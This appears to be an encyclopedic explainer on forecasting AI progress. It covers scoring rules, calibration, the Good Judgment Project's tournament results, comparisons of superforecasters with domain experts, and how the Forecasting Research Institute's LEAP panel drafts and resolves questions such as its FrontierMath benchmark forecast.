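# Forecasting AI progress: AI-specific judgement compared with general forecasting methods

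## What a forecast about AI is and how it is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the practice of estimating how fast AI systems will improve and how they will affect business, work and public life. The estimates come from surveys of researchers, websites where anyone can enter a probability, and models that project measured trends. They can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It reports that estimates of AGI's arrival from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, while the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers was 2047 for a similar milestone. People also disagree about how to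 get reliable estimates. Some would find and train better forecasters, whatever the subject, while others would focus on studying AI itself.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) separates time-series forecasting, in which a formula extrapolates from past measurements, from judgemental forecasting, in which a person weighs evidence and states a probability or a quantity. Forecasts about AI often combine the two, since many people start with a trend and then adjust it.

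### What makes a prediction checkable

A proper forecast has a precise question, a date, a named source that settles the answer, and a probability. If the answer is a number, the forecaster gives a median or a range instead of a probability. Forecasters call settling a question "resolution". "AI will probably transform science soon" can't be checked because it sets no deadline and doesn't define a transformation, and "probably" could mean 60% or 90%, as Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out.

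For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with top records in past tournaments). The institute asked them to forecast the longest "time horizon" that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026 at 80% success. A model's time horizon, as published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is the length of software task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

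The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, discusses a question about whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve "yes" as soon as someone lands, but it can't resolve "no" until 2030. Many AI questions have the same structure. If a batch of them is scored before the deadline, it will include only "yes" results, and forecasters who gave high probabilities will look better than they are.

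### Two scoring rules

When Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to grade rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, the aim was a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over N questions,

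Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability q that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

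Log score = ln(q)

Here higher is better. The best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened scores minus infinity.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the probability that an AI system will pass a certain professional exam by 31 December. Ana says 5%, Ben says 20%, and a system passes.

| | Ana (5%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happens | 0.9025 | 0.64 |
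| Brier score, had it not happened | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Log score, event happens | −3.00 | −1.61 |
| Log score, had it not happened | −0.05 | −0.22 |

Ben wins under both rules, though both forecasters thought the event unlikely and both did worse than the Brier score of 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. One question cannot show that Ben is the better forecaster. If they gave the same two answers to 100 such questions and 5 of the events happened, Ana would do better, with an average Brier score of 0.0475 against Ben's 0.07. If 20 happened, Ben would do better, with 0.16 against Ana's 0.1825. The two rules can also disagree. If 12 happened, Ana would be ahead on the Brier score (0.1105 against 0.112) and Ben on the log score (−0.389 against −0.405), because the log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99%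 to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

Both rules are "proper". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper rule as one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and a strictly proper rule as one under which no other report does as well. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability b but reports p expects to score b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals b. A more obvious rule, under which people score the probability they gave to the outcome and higher is better, is not proper. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecaster who says 17% averages 0.72 under that rule, while one who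 says 5% averages 0.80.

Brier scores are hard to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50%, and 0.09 becomes 70%. The conversion doesn't change rankings, but on a single question the index equals the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is the faulty rule from the die example. After a reader raised the point, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that it had been wrong to describe the index as strictly proper.

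Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so someone who answers only easy questions can outscore a better forecaster who answers hard ones. Metaculus adjusts for this with a "peer score", which compares each person's log score with everyone else's on the same question.

### Calibration, base rates, medians and trends

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, but the high probabilities were too high. A forecaster can be well calibrated just by giving the long-run average every day. A more useful forecaster also moves towards 0% or 100% when the evidence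 allows.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. Forecasters can start from it, and their scores can be compared with what it would have earned. In Brier's example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A score means little without that comparison. Ana's 0.0475 in the invented example was excellent, but it required no ability to tell one question from another. Base rates are harder to find for AI. A forecaster can count how often the leading score on earlier tests rose by 20 points in a year, but AGI has no earlier cases to count. Rare events are also a problem. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. People who say "almost zero" will have a better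 record than those who say 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average.

Aggregation combines many forecasts into one, most often by taking the median, the middle value when the forecasts are put in order. If five people date a milestone at 2029, 2031, 2034, 2050 and 2200, the median is 2034 and the mean is almost 2069, because the one extreme answer raises the mean by decades but barely affects the median. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland summarizes a yearly AI survey by taking the median of the forecasters' own medians. Metaculus reports that its community median beats most of the individuals who contribute to it, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Errors that most forecasters share remain, and the median does not show how far apart the forecasts are.

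Trend extrapolation extends a measured series by assuming that its rate of change will stay the same. If a quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at h₀ × 2^(t/d). Sarma and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours after about 2.4 doublings, around September 2027. With a doubling time of four months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and its results depend on the scale used. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the Brier scores of successive language models and projected that the models would match superforecasters in March 2027. A straight line fitted to the same results on the Brier Index gave May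 2027.

### Four kinds of AI question

The survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) shows the range of things people try to forecast about AI. It drew 421 respondents between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, it had five questions on benchmarks, four on the risk categories in which OpenAI grades its models, one on revenue and one on how prominent AI would be in the public mind. All of them came due within about a year. Questions with later dates and vaguer wording are much harder to check.

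Some forecasting questions are about AI systems' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside testers use to evaluate them. These questions often resolve within months, and the answer is a published number. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard, and that outside testers often get lower scores than developers report. A question writer therefore has to specify which version of a model counts and who runs the test. Benchmarks also become less informative once the leading models have similar scores. On MMLU, a test across 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Later models bunched in the high 80s, so forecasters would have learned little about progress from a question about the next leading score.

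**Inputs and revenue.** Inputs are the chips, computing power and money that go into building AI. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, so their revenue and capital spending are some of the most reliable data forecasters have. Private companies disclose less. Computing power is even harder to measure because developers often withhold the details and outsiders have to estimate them. These estimates suggest that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

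**Social effects.** These questions concern jobs, productivity, public opinion and harm. A poll can settle a question about opinion within a year, but effects on the economy may take much longer to appear. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software spreads faster than electric motors did. Once a change shows up in the statistics, someone still has to decide how much of it AI caused. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies, a ranking that no official statistic measures. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to "technology of the century", the level of electricity.

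Lifland reports that the combined forecast in the 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public prominence. This early result is useful, but the survey had only one question on revenue and one on prominence.

**Distant milestones.** AGI is the main example, and forecast dates for it depend heavily on how it is defined. The institute's 2026 question required a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the institute's expert panel agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues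 cite, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Nobody can rank forecasters by the accuracy of their AGI dates until AGI arrives.

### Where to put money and talent

Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had made forecasting a separate grantmaking area. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its forecasting fund, which closed on 30 March. The organisation now makes its key forecasting grants through other programmes, including the one for AI.

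Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold, argues in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruist donors have put nearly $100 million into forecasting without tangible gains. In a reply to the essay, Lifland distinguished two activities that are both called forecasting. The first is tournament-style forecasting, in which many people each spend a little time on a well-defined question and the result is a number. The second is long research projects on AI, whose main value lies in new ways of thinking about the problem. Lifland was more enthusiastic about the second, but expected tournaments to become more useful as AGI gets closer and the questions become easier to define.

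The next grant, or the next year of a capable person's time, could go to finding and training people who forecast well on any subject. It could instead go to improving forecasts about AI in particular, through better questions, better measurements, and regular surveys of people who build and study AI systems. Or it could go to small teams that build models and scenarios of AI progress.

These options overlap a good deal, since generalists answer AI questions on Metaculus and in the institute's surveys, and AI researchers enter forecasting contests. Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, explains in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute seeks out specialists who would not normally use a forecasting platform and also surveys generalists with strong records. The disagreement is about whether extra accuracy comes from practice with probabilities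 or from knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for weighting one over the other when forecasting AGI.

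## The case for training and selecting general forecasters

Advocates of investing in general forecasters rely mainly on research led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It began with about 28,000 predictions that Tetlock collected between 1984 and 2003 from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that these experts did only slightly better than chance on average, and usually worse than simple rules that extended past trends. They did especially badly on questions three to five years out. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds did better than those who fitted every event into one big theory.

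Many readers of Tetlock's book concluded that well-informed amateurs forecast as well as experts. Gavin Leech checked this after publishing *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of the evidence written with Misha Yagudin for the research consultancy Arb. He found that the "dilettantes" in Tetlock's main comparison had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area, and that undergraduates did far worse than the experts. Tetlock's study is a reason to doubt that deep knowledge of one country helps much in forecasting its politics, but it gives no reason to think that forecasters can do without a background in the subject.

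### The IARPA tournament

Tetlock had chosen the experts for their credentials. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament to find out how accurate forecasts could become if researchers chose, trained and combined forecasters for accuracy. Five university-based groups answered the same questions and were scored by the same rule. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue that such contests reveal which people, teams or algorithms do best on which topics. Their group, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years.

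*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the project also ran inside the tournament. In the first year, 1,593 volunteers stated probabilities directly and another 653 traded on prediction markets. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could change their answers until a question closed, and their score was their average error over the days it was open. The 199 questions in the first two years stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102. Everyone who answered enough questions earned the same small fee, whatever their accuracy.

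The researchers randomly assigned people to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. For the second year, they also put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people they called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12. The table shows second-year results for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores are on Brier's original scale, where a forecaster who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5.

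| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, trained individuals had about 8% less error than untrained individuals. Untrained teams had 18% less error than untrained individuals, and superforecasters had about a third less error than trained teams. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week, and training made no visible difference to teams in the last week.

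Mellers and colleagues also split the scores into calibration and the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Training and teamwork improved both, and much of the superforecasters' lead came from the second. Most groups were well calibrated except when they were certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, largely because people failed to update them.

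The superforecasters' second year is the best evidence that forecasting is a skill. If luck had put them in the top 2%, their scores should have fallen back towards the average, but Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that top performers avoided this decline two years in a row. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that, in the same research, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

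Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams and answering 95 questions each against 61. Because scores were averaged over days, forecasters gained by updating soon after relevant news. Updating can't account for the whole lead, because superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week. But the researchers moved all 60 into elite teams, so nobody knows how well they would have done alone and with ordinary effort. An organisation that copies the method needs talented people who are also willing to spend the time.

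*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training experiment, counting only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Trained forecasters scored 10 to 12% better than untrained ones in the first two years and 6 to 7% better in the last two. The advantage lasted through seasons of about nine months, even though the course took less than an hour. But the project taught the course again each year, so the results don't show whether a single session would still help several years later.

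*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, disputes the cause of these gains. It uses a model that estimates each person's underlying ability from their forecasting choices. With other variables held constant, the effects of teams and training on ability shrank, mostly disappeared or even reversed. Superforecasters also differed from everyone else in traits linked to strategic answering, so it is hard to say why they scored better. Mellers and colleagues had already checked whether trained people and teams did better only because they forecast later or more often, and the effects survived. A funder who only wants accurate answers to similar questions may not care whether training raised ability or changed how people played the tournament, but the difference matters more if the funder wants those people to forecast a new subject such as AI.

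### What the training taught

In the first year the project tested two courses. One taught people to build scenarios by questioning their own views, imagining plausible best and worst cases, and looking for hidden assumptions. The other taught probabilistic reasoning and became the core of the later versions.

In the probability course, forecasters learn to start with a base rate from similar past cases. If the question is about a quantity that changes over time, they cautiously extend the historical trend. Next, they average several estimates, for example from polls, models and expert panels. They then consult any mathematical or statistical model that covers the question, and finally check for predictable biases, such as overconfidence or a habit of noticing only the evidence that fits their view.

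Later versions of the course put more weight on finding the right information, updating forecasts when news arrived and reviewing old forecasts to learn from mistakes. They also included advice to decide how much effort each question deserved. From the third year, a politics module covered powerful actors and their preferences, the rules of institutions, other political perspectives and unexpected shocks.

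One first-year question, opened on 1 September 2011, shows how the early steps work. It asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. If the risk is the same every day, the probability with t of the 122 days left is 1 − 0.8^(t/122), which gives about 11% at the halfway point and 4% with 20 days left. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their method was sensible, but anyone who gives low probabilities to rare events will sometimes score badly when one occurs.

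In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts explained with comparison classes had an average error score of 0.17, against 0.42 for all forecasts explained with any principle and 0.49 in the untrained group. The politics principles were not linked to accuracy in this way. Forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that the general-purpose part of the course improved accuracy more than the part about politics.

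Knowledge of the subject still mattered. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) analyses more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and lists political knowledge among the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training and teamwork. A short lesson about politics may do little for people who already follow it closely. Chang and colleagues found that ability, motivation, training and frequent updating together explained only 10 to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people. Aptitude tests would therefore miss much of what makes a good forecaster, and an organisation does better to look at past scores.

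### Weighting and extremizing

The Good Judgment Project improved its results further by using an algorithm to combine forecasts. Its best method weighted forecasters partly by their past accuracy and gave less weight to older forecasts. It then moved the combined probability further from 50%, a step called extremizing.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the third has the best record. Their weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A common way to combine them is to convert each probability into log odds, take the weighted average, multiply it by a number a, and convert the result back:

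L = Σ wᵢ × ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Combined probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−aL))

The plain average of the three forecasts is 70%. L is about 1.03, so the combined forecast is 74% with a set to 1, which means no extremizing, and 89% with a set to 2. On the usual 0-to-1 Brier scale, extremizing cuts the error from 0.07 to 0.01 if the event happens and raises it from 0.54 to 0.79 if it doesn't. It lowers the expected error only if events like this one happen more than about 81% of the time, so the right value of a has to be estimated from earlier questions.

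Extremizing, which moves an average forecast further from 50%, can help because each person may hold a different piece of the evidence. Imagine that an event starts at even odds and three people each find an independent clue that makes it twice as likely to happen as not. Each will forecast 67%, so their average will also be 67%. Someone who had all three clues would put the odds at 8 to 1, or 89%. If the three had all found the same clue, 67% would be correct and extremizing would make the forecast worse. *Better forecasting* explains that extremizing imitates the effect of people sharing information, and that people who all have the same information have nothing to share.

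Algorithms add little to the accuracy of superforecasters, perhaps because superforecasters already share what they know in their teams. Selecting forecasters seems to help however an organisation collects its forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares prediction markets with polls that ask for probabilities directly, and reports that the two were equally good at identifying elite forecasters and that small, select crowds did better in both.

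### Generalists against analysts and experts

The best-known claim about superforecasters comes from a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius, which reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepted communications. Leech and Yagudin looked for the study behind the claim and found only one that came close.

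In that study, Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The analysts had traded on a prediction market run for the intelligence agencies, and the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm had 34.7% less error than that market. But the algorithm used forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues also chose it after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it. When both groups used a prediction market, the project's forecasters and the analysts did about equally well. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Leech and Yagudin conclude that part of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts.

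Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasts. In *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, they accept that there are no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They add that a market made up only of superforecasters, which started a year later, did about as well as the winning algorithm. This is indirect evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market too. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their expertise. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

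Few studies compare generalists with experts in the experts' own field. Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but far less sure that they beat experts. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research in their review didn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using superforecasters together with experts.

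Large experiments support training, selecting and combining forecasters, but there is little evidence that the resulting forecasters beat specialists. A 3% advantage in one unpublished study would not justify choosing them over people who know a field well, particularly if those people could take the same hour of training.

### A million resolved questions

There is much more evidence on crowds that nobody selected or trained. The psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues analysed 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. PNAS published their study, first circulated as *The knowability of the future*, in October 2026. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a 70% probability.

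The paper's central result, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. They were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They became more accurate as the deadline approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

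The study covered 12 domains, including technology. The crowds gave probabilities that were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for events connected with elections. Gilead told the Israeli newspaper Globes that security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time, and that sport and economics made up 80% of the questions. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on technology, which is a much wider category than AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), which analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, also found that calibration depends on the subject and on how far away the outcome is.

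The PNAS study supports the idea that combining many people's judgements produces usable probabilities across very different subjects, but it doesn't test whether training or selecting forecasters would have improved those probabilities. In *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, Good Judgment compared its own superforecasters with a market and found them more accurate on central banks' interest-rate decisions. The company stands to benefit from that result, and the test covered only 25 meetings.

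### Why the skill might carry over to AI

The main reason to expect generalists to do well on AI is that little in their method depends on the subject. IARPA's questions ranged from wars and elections to trade and currencies, and no one could have been an expert in all of them. The people who did best one year also did best the next, on new questions. Chang and colleagues argue that base rates helped even with events that sceptics call unique, such as Greece leaving the euro. A forecaster could treat many AI questions the same way, for example by asking how often companies release products on schedule.

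Forecasting contests could also help organisations choose among AI specialists. Ruhl thinks much of their promise lies in identifying experts more reliably than doctorates do. On this view, an organisation would train and score anyone willing to forecast, including AI researchers, and then listen to those with the best records.

Leech and Yagudin were more doubtful about generalist forecasters on AI than on politics. They argue that a forecaster needs to understand machine learning to predict which abilities will emerge as models grow. They gave a 40% probability to the view that domain knowledge could significantly improve such predictions, and that it might be better to look for competent machine-learning practitioners who enjoy forecasting. The tournament could not settle how well generalists forecast AI, but their results on AI questions have since been recorded.

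Its questions also had short time horizons. None of the 199 in the first two years stayed open for more than 14 months, and most decisions that depend on AI forecasts involve longer periods. The Metaculus Cup, which an AI system won in September 2026, covers only four months. Short questions give forecasters quick and clear feedback, and Mellers and colleagues point out that other well-calibrated groups, such as weather forecasters and expert bridge players, also had such feedback. Forecasters get no practice with this kind of feedback on distant AI milestones.

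*Long range subjective probability* (2016) suggests that a fair test of expertise over decades should use things that change slowly, such as national borders or the spread of nuclear weapons, because outcomes like the winner of a presidential election 25 years away are too hard for anyone to predict. Forecasters can study how often borders moved in the past, and this kind of study is the step in the training most closely linked to accuracy. It is also the hardest step to apply to AGI, which has no such history.

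## The case for asking about AI directly

Base rates for AI can go out of date within months. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems for its Millennium Prizes, and by July 2025 mathematicians had solved one. At that rate, there was about a 9% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027. In August 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) whether AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, and many of those who gave low probabilities pointed to the historical record (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation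 could take several years.

One surprise doesn't prove that 10% was a bad forecast. But a long record will mislead whenever the rate of progress has changed, and people who study AI may be able to notice the change. Todd, who sits on the panel, writes that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He had correctly expected four sources of progress to keep working: training on more data, further training by trial and error, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act in steps. Yet he gave only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, which suggests that knowing what drives progress helps more in predicting its direction than its speed.

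Technical knowledge also matters for reading a benchmark. Todd points out that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who doesn't know this may think that a model scoring 4% has made little progress. People who know the field can also ask questions that a generalist would be unlikely to think of. In a pilot survey, for example, METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems got certain results on tests of their ability to do AI research.

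The other argument is about whose forecasts to trust. The PNAS study showed that crowds with a good overall record can still misjudge technology. The direct way to find out who forecasts AI well is to score people on AI questions. LEAP mixes questions that resolve within months with questions about 2030 and 2040, so that the institute can identify the most accurate panellists and see what they expect in the longer run.

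### One question from draft to resolution

In the first LEAP survey, held in summer 2025, panellists forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach on the FrontierMath benchmark by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark, which consists of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve.

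The institute gave them a baseline of 19%, the share of problems that the best model, o4-mini, solved on 16 April 2025. The question covered the three existing tiers of difficulty and excluded a much harder fourth tier that Epoch was adding at the time. Without that exclusion, it would have been unclear whether a score on the larger set was comparable with the baseline.

The question set no limit on tools or computing power, so these depended on how Epoch AI ran its tests. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that a model must submit its answer as a Python function, and refers readers to logs that show settings such as how much reasoning effort the model used. A developer could get a higher score by allowing many attempts or spending far more on each problem, but that score would count only if Epoch reported it. A question about what AI can do at an ordinary price would need a spending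 limit.

Epoch's reported score settles the answer, once a member of the institute's staff has confirmed it. The institute also wrote rules for what to do if that became impossible:

- If Epoch changes the problems, the institute will pay Epoch or another tester to run leading models on the April 2025 version.
- If nobody has reported a score in the year before a deadline, perhaps because models have passed 90% and testers have lost interest, the institute will settle the question with at least three outside experts.
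- If a model saw the problems in training and this substantially raised its score, the institute may adjust or reject the result.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so the rule about training is especially relevant. Other question writers leave more to their own discretion. In the prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the creator told traders that it would resolve on a best guess from public information if Epoch changed the benchmark and would not supply scores on the original.

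Each panellist gave three numbers for each deadline: a median, a value that the score had a 25% chance of falling below, and a value that it had a 75% chance of falling below. If q is the forecast for a percentile τ (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and y is the actual score, the penalty is

τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is lower

Suppose a forecaster gave 25%, 35% and 50% as their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the score turned out to be 40%. The penalties are 3.75, 2.5 and 2.5, or 8.75 in total. Someone who gave a narrow range of 20%, 22% and 25% would get a total penalty of 25.25. At the 75th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large for a forecast that is too low as for one that is too high, so forecasters do best by giving the value they really think the score has a 75% chance of falling below.

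The best score was 40% at the end of 2025, according to Todd, and 94% by September 2026. The technology blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch's June 2026 revision of the benchmark corrected 135 problems, removed 12 and raised scores across the board, which suggests that the old answer key had marked correct answers as wrong. The three tiers in LEAP's question shrank from 300 problems to 295. The median expert's forecast of 75% by 2030 refers to the faulty version. For the 2028 and 2031 deadlines, the institute therefore has to get leading models tested on a version that Epoch has replaced, and a model that solves nearly everything may still score lower on it than on the revised one.

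Careful drafting does not remove every problem. In an earlier survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI found that many respondents had expected developers to keep high scores quiet to avoid scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do. The Forecasting Research Institute dropped a LEAP question about AI in schools because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

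In another LEAP question, forecasters read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what share of panellists would choose each as the best match in 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected. A forecaster who expects 23% of a panel to choose an option may think it has almost no chance of winning the most votes.

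### How LEAP recruits and pays its panel

The institute wanted experts that policymakers would be likely to consult. By the end of the third round, 339 of them had completed at least one survey.

| Group | People | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers, and authors of top-rated papers at two leading conferences |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million |
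| Economists | 68 | Highly cited authors on technology and AI, and a standing panel of prominent US economists |
| AI policy specialists | 119 | Research staff at think tanks that work on AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment's list |
| US public | 1,400 | People who had put effort into the institute's earlier studies |

The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. It asked each invitee to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, to avoid recruiting circles of friends who think alike.

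Most of the experts Murphy and colleagues approached did not take part. Of the 4,013 people listed in the four expert recruiting pools, 280 (about 7%) participated. The rate was 11% for policy staff and 3.5% for industry, but 60 of the 67 invited superforecasters joined.

The Forecasting Research Institute sends out surveys roughly once a month, each with five or six questions, and plans to continue for at least three years. The ninth survey closed on 10 June 2026, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The number of experts who completed a survey dropped by 23% between the first and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

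The Forecasting Research Institute repeats some questions each year to see whether the same people have changed their minds. If it surveyed a new sample each time, it could not tell whether opinions had changed or different people had simply given different answers. The first question it repeated was about AI's rank among historic technologies by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The institute reports that, among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

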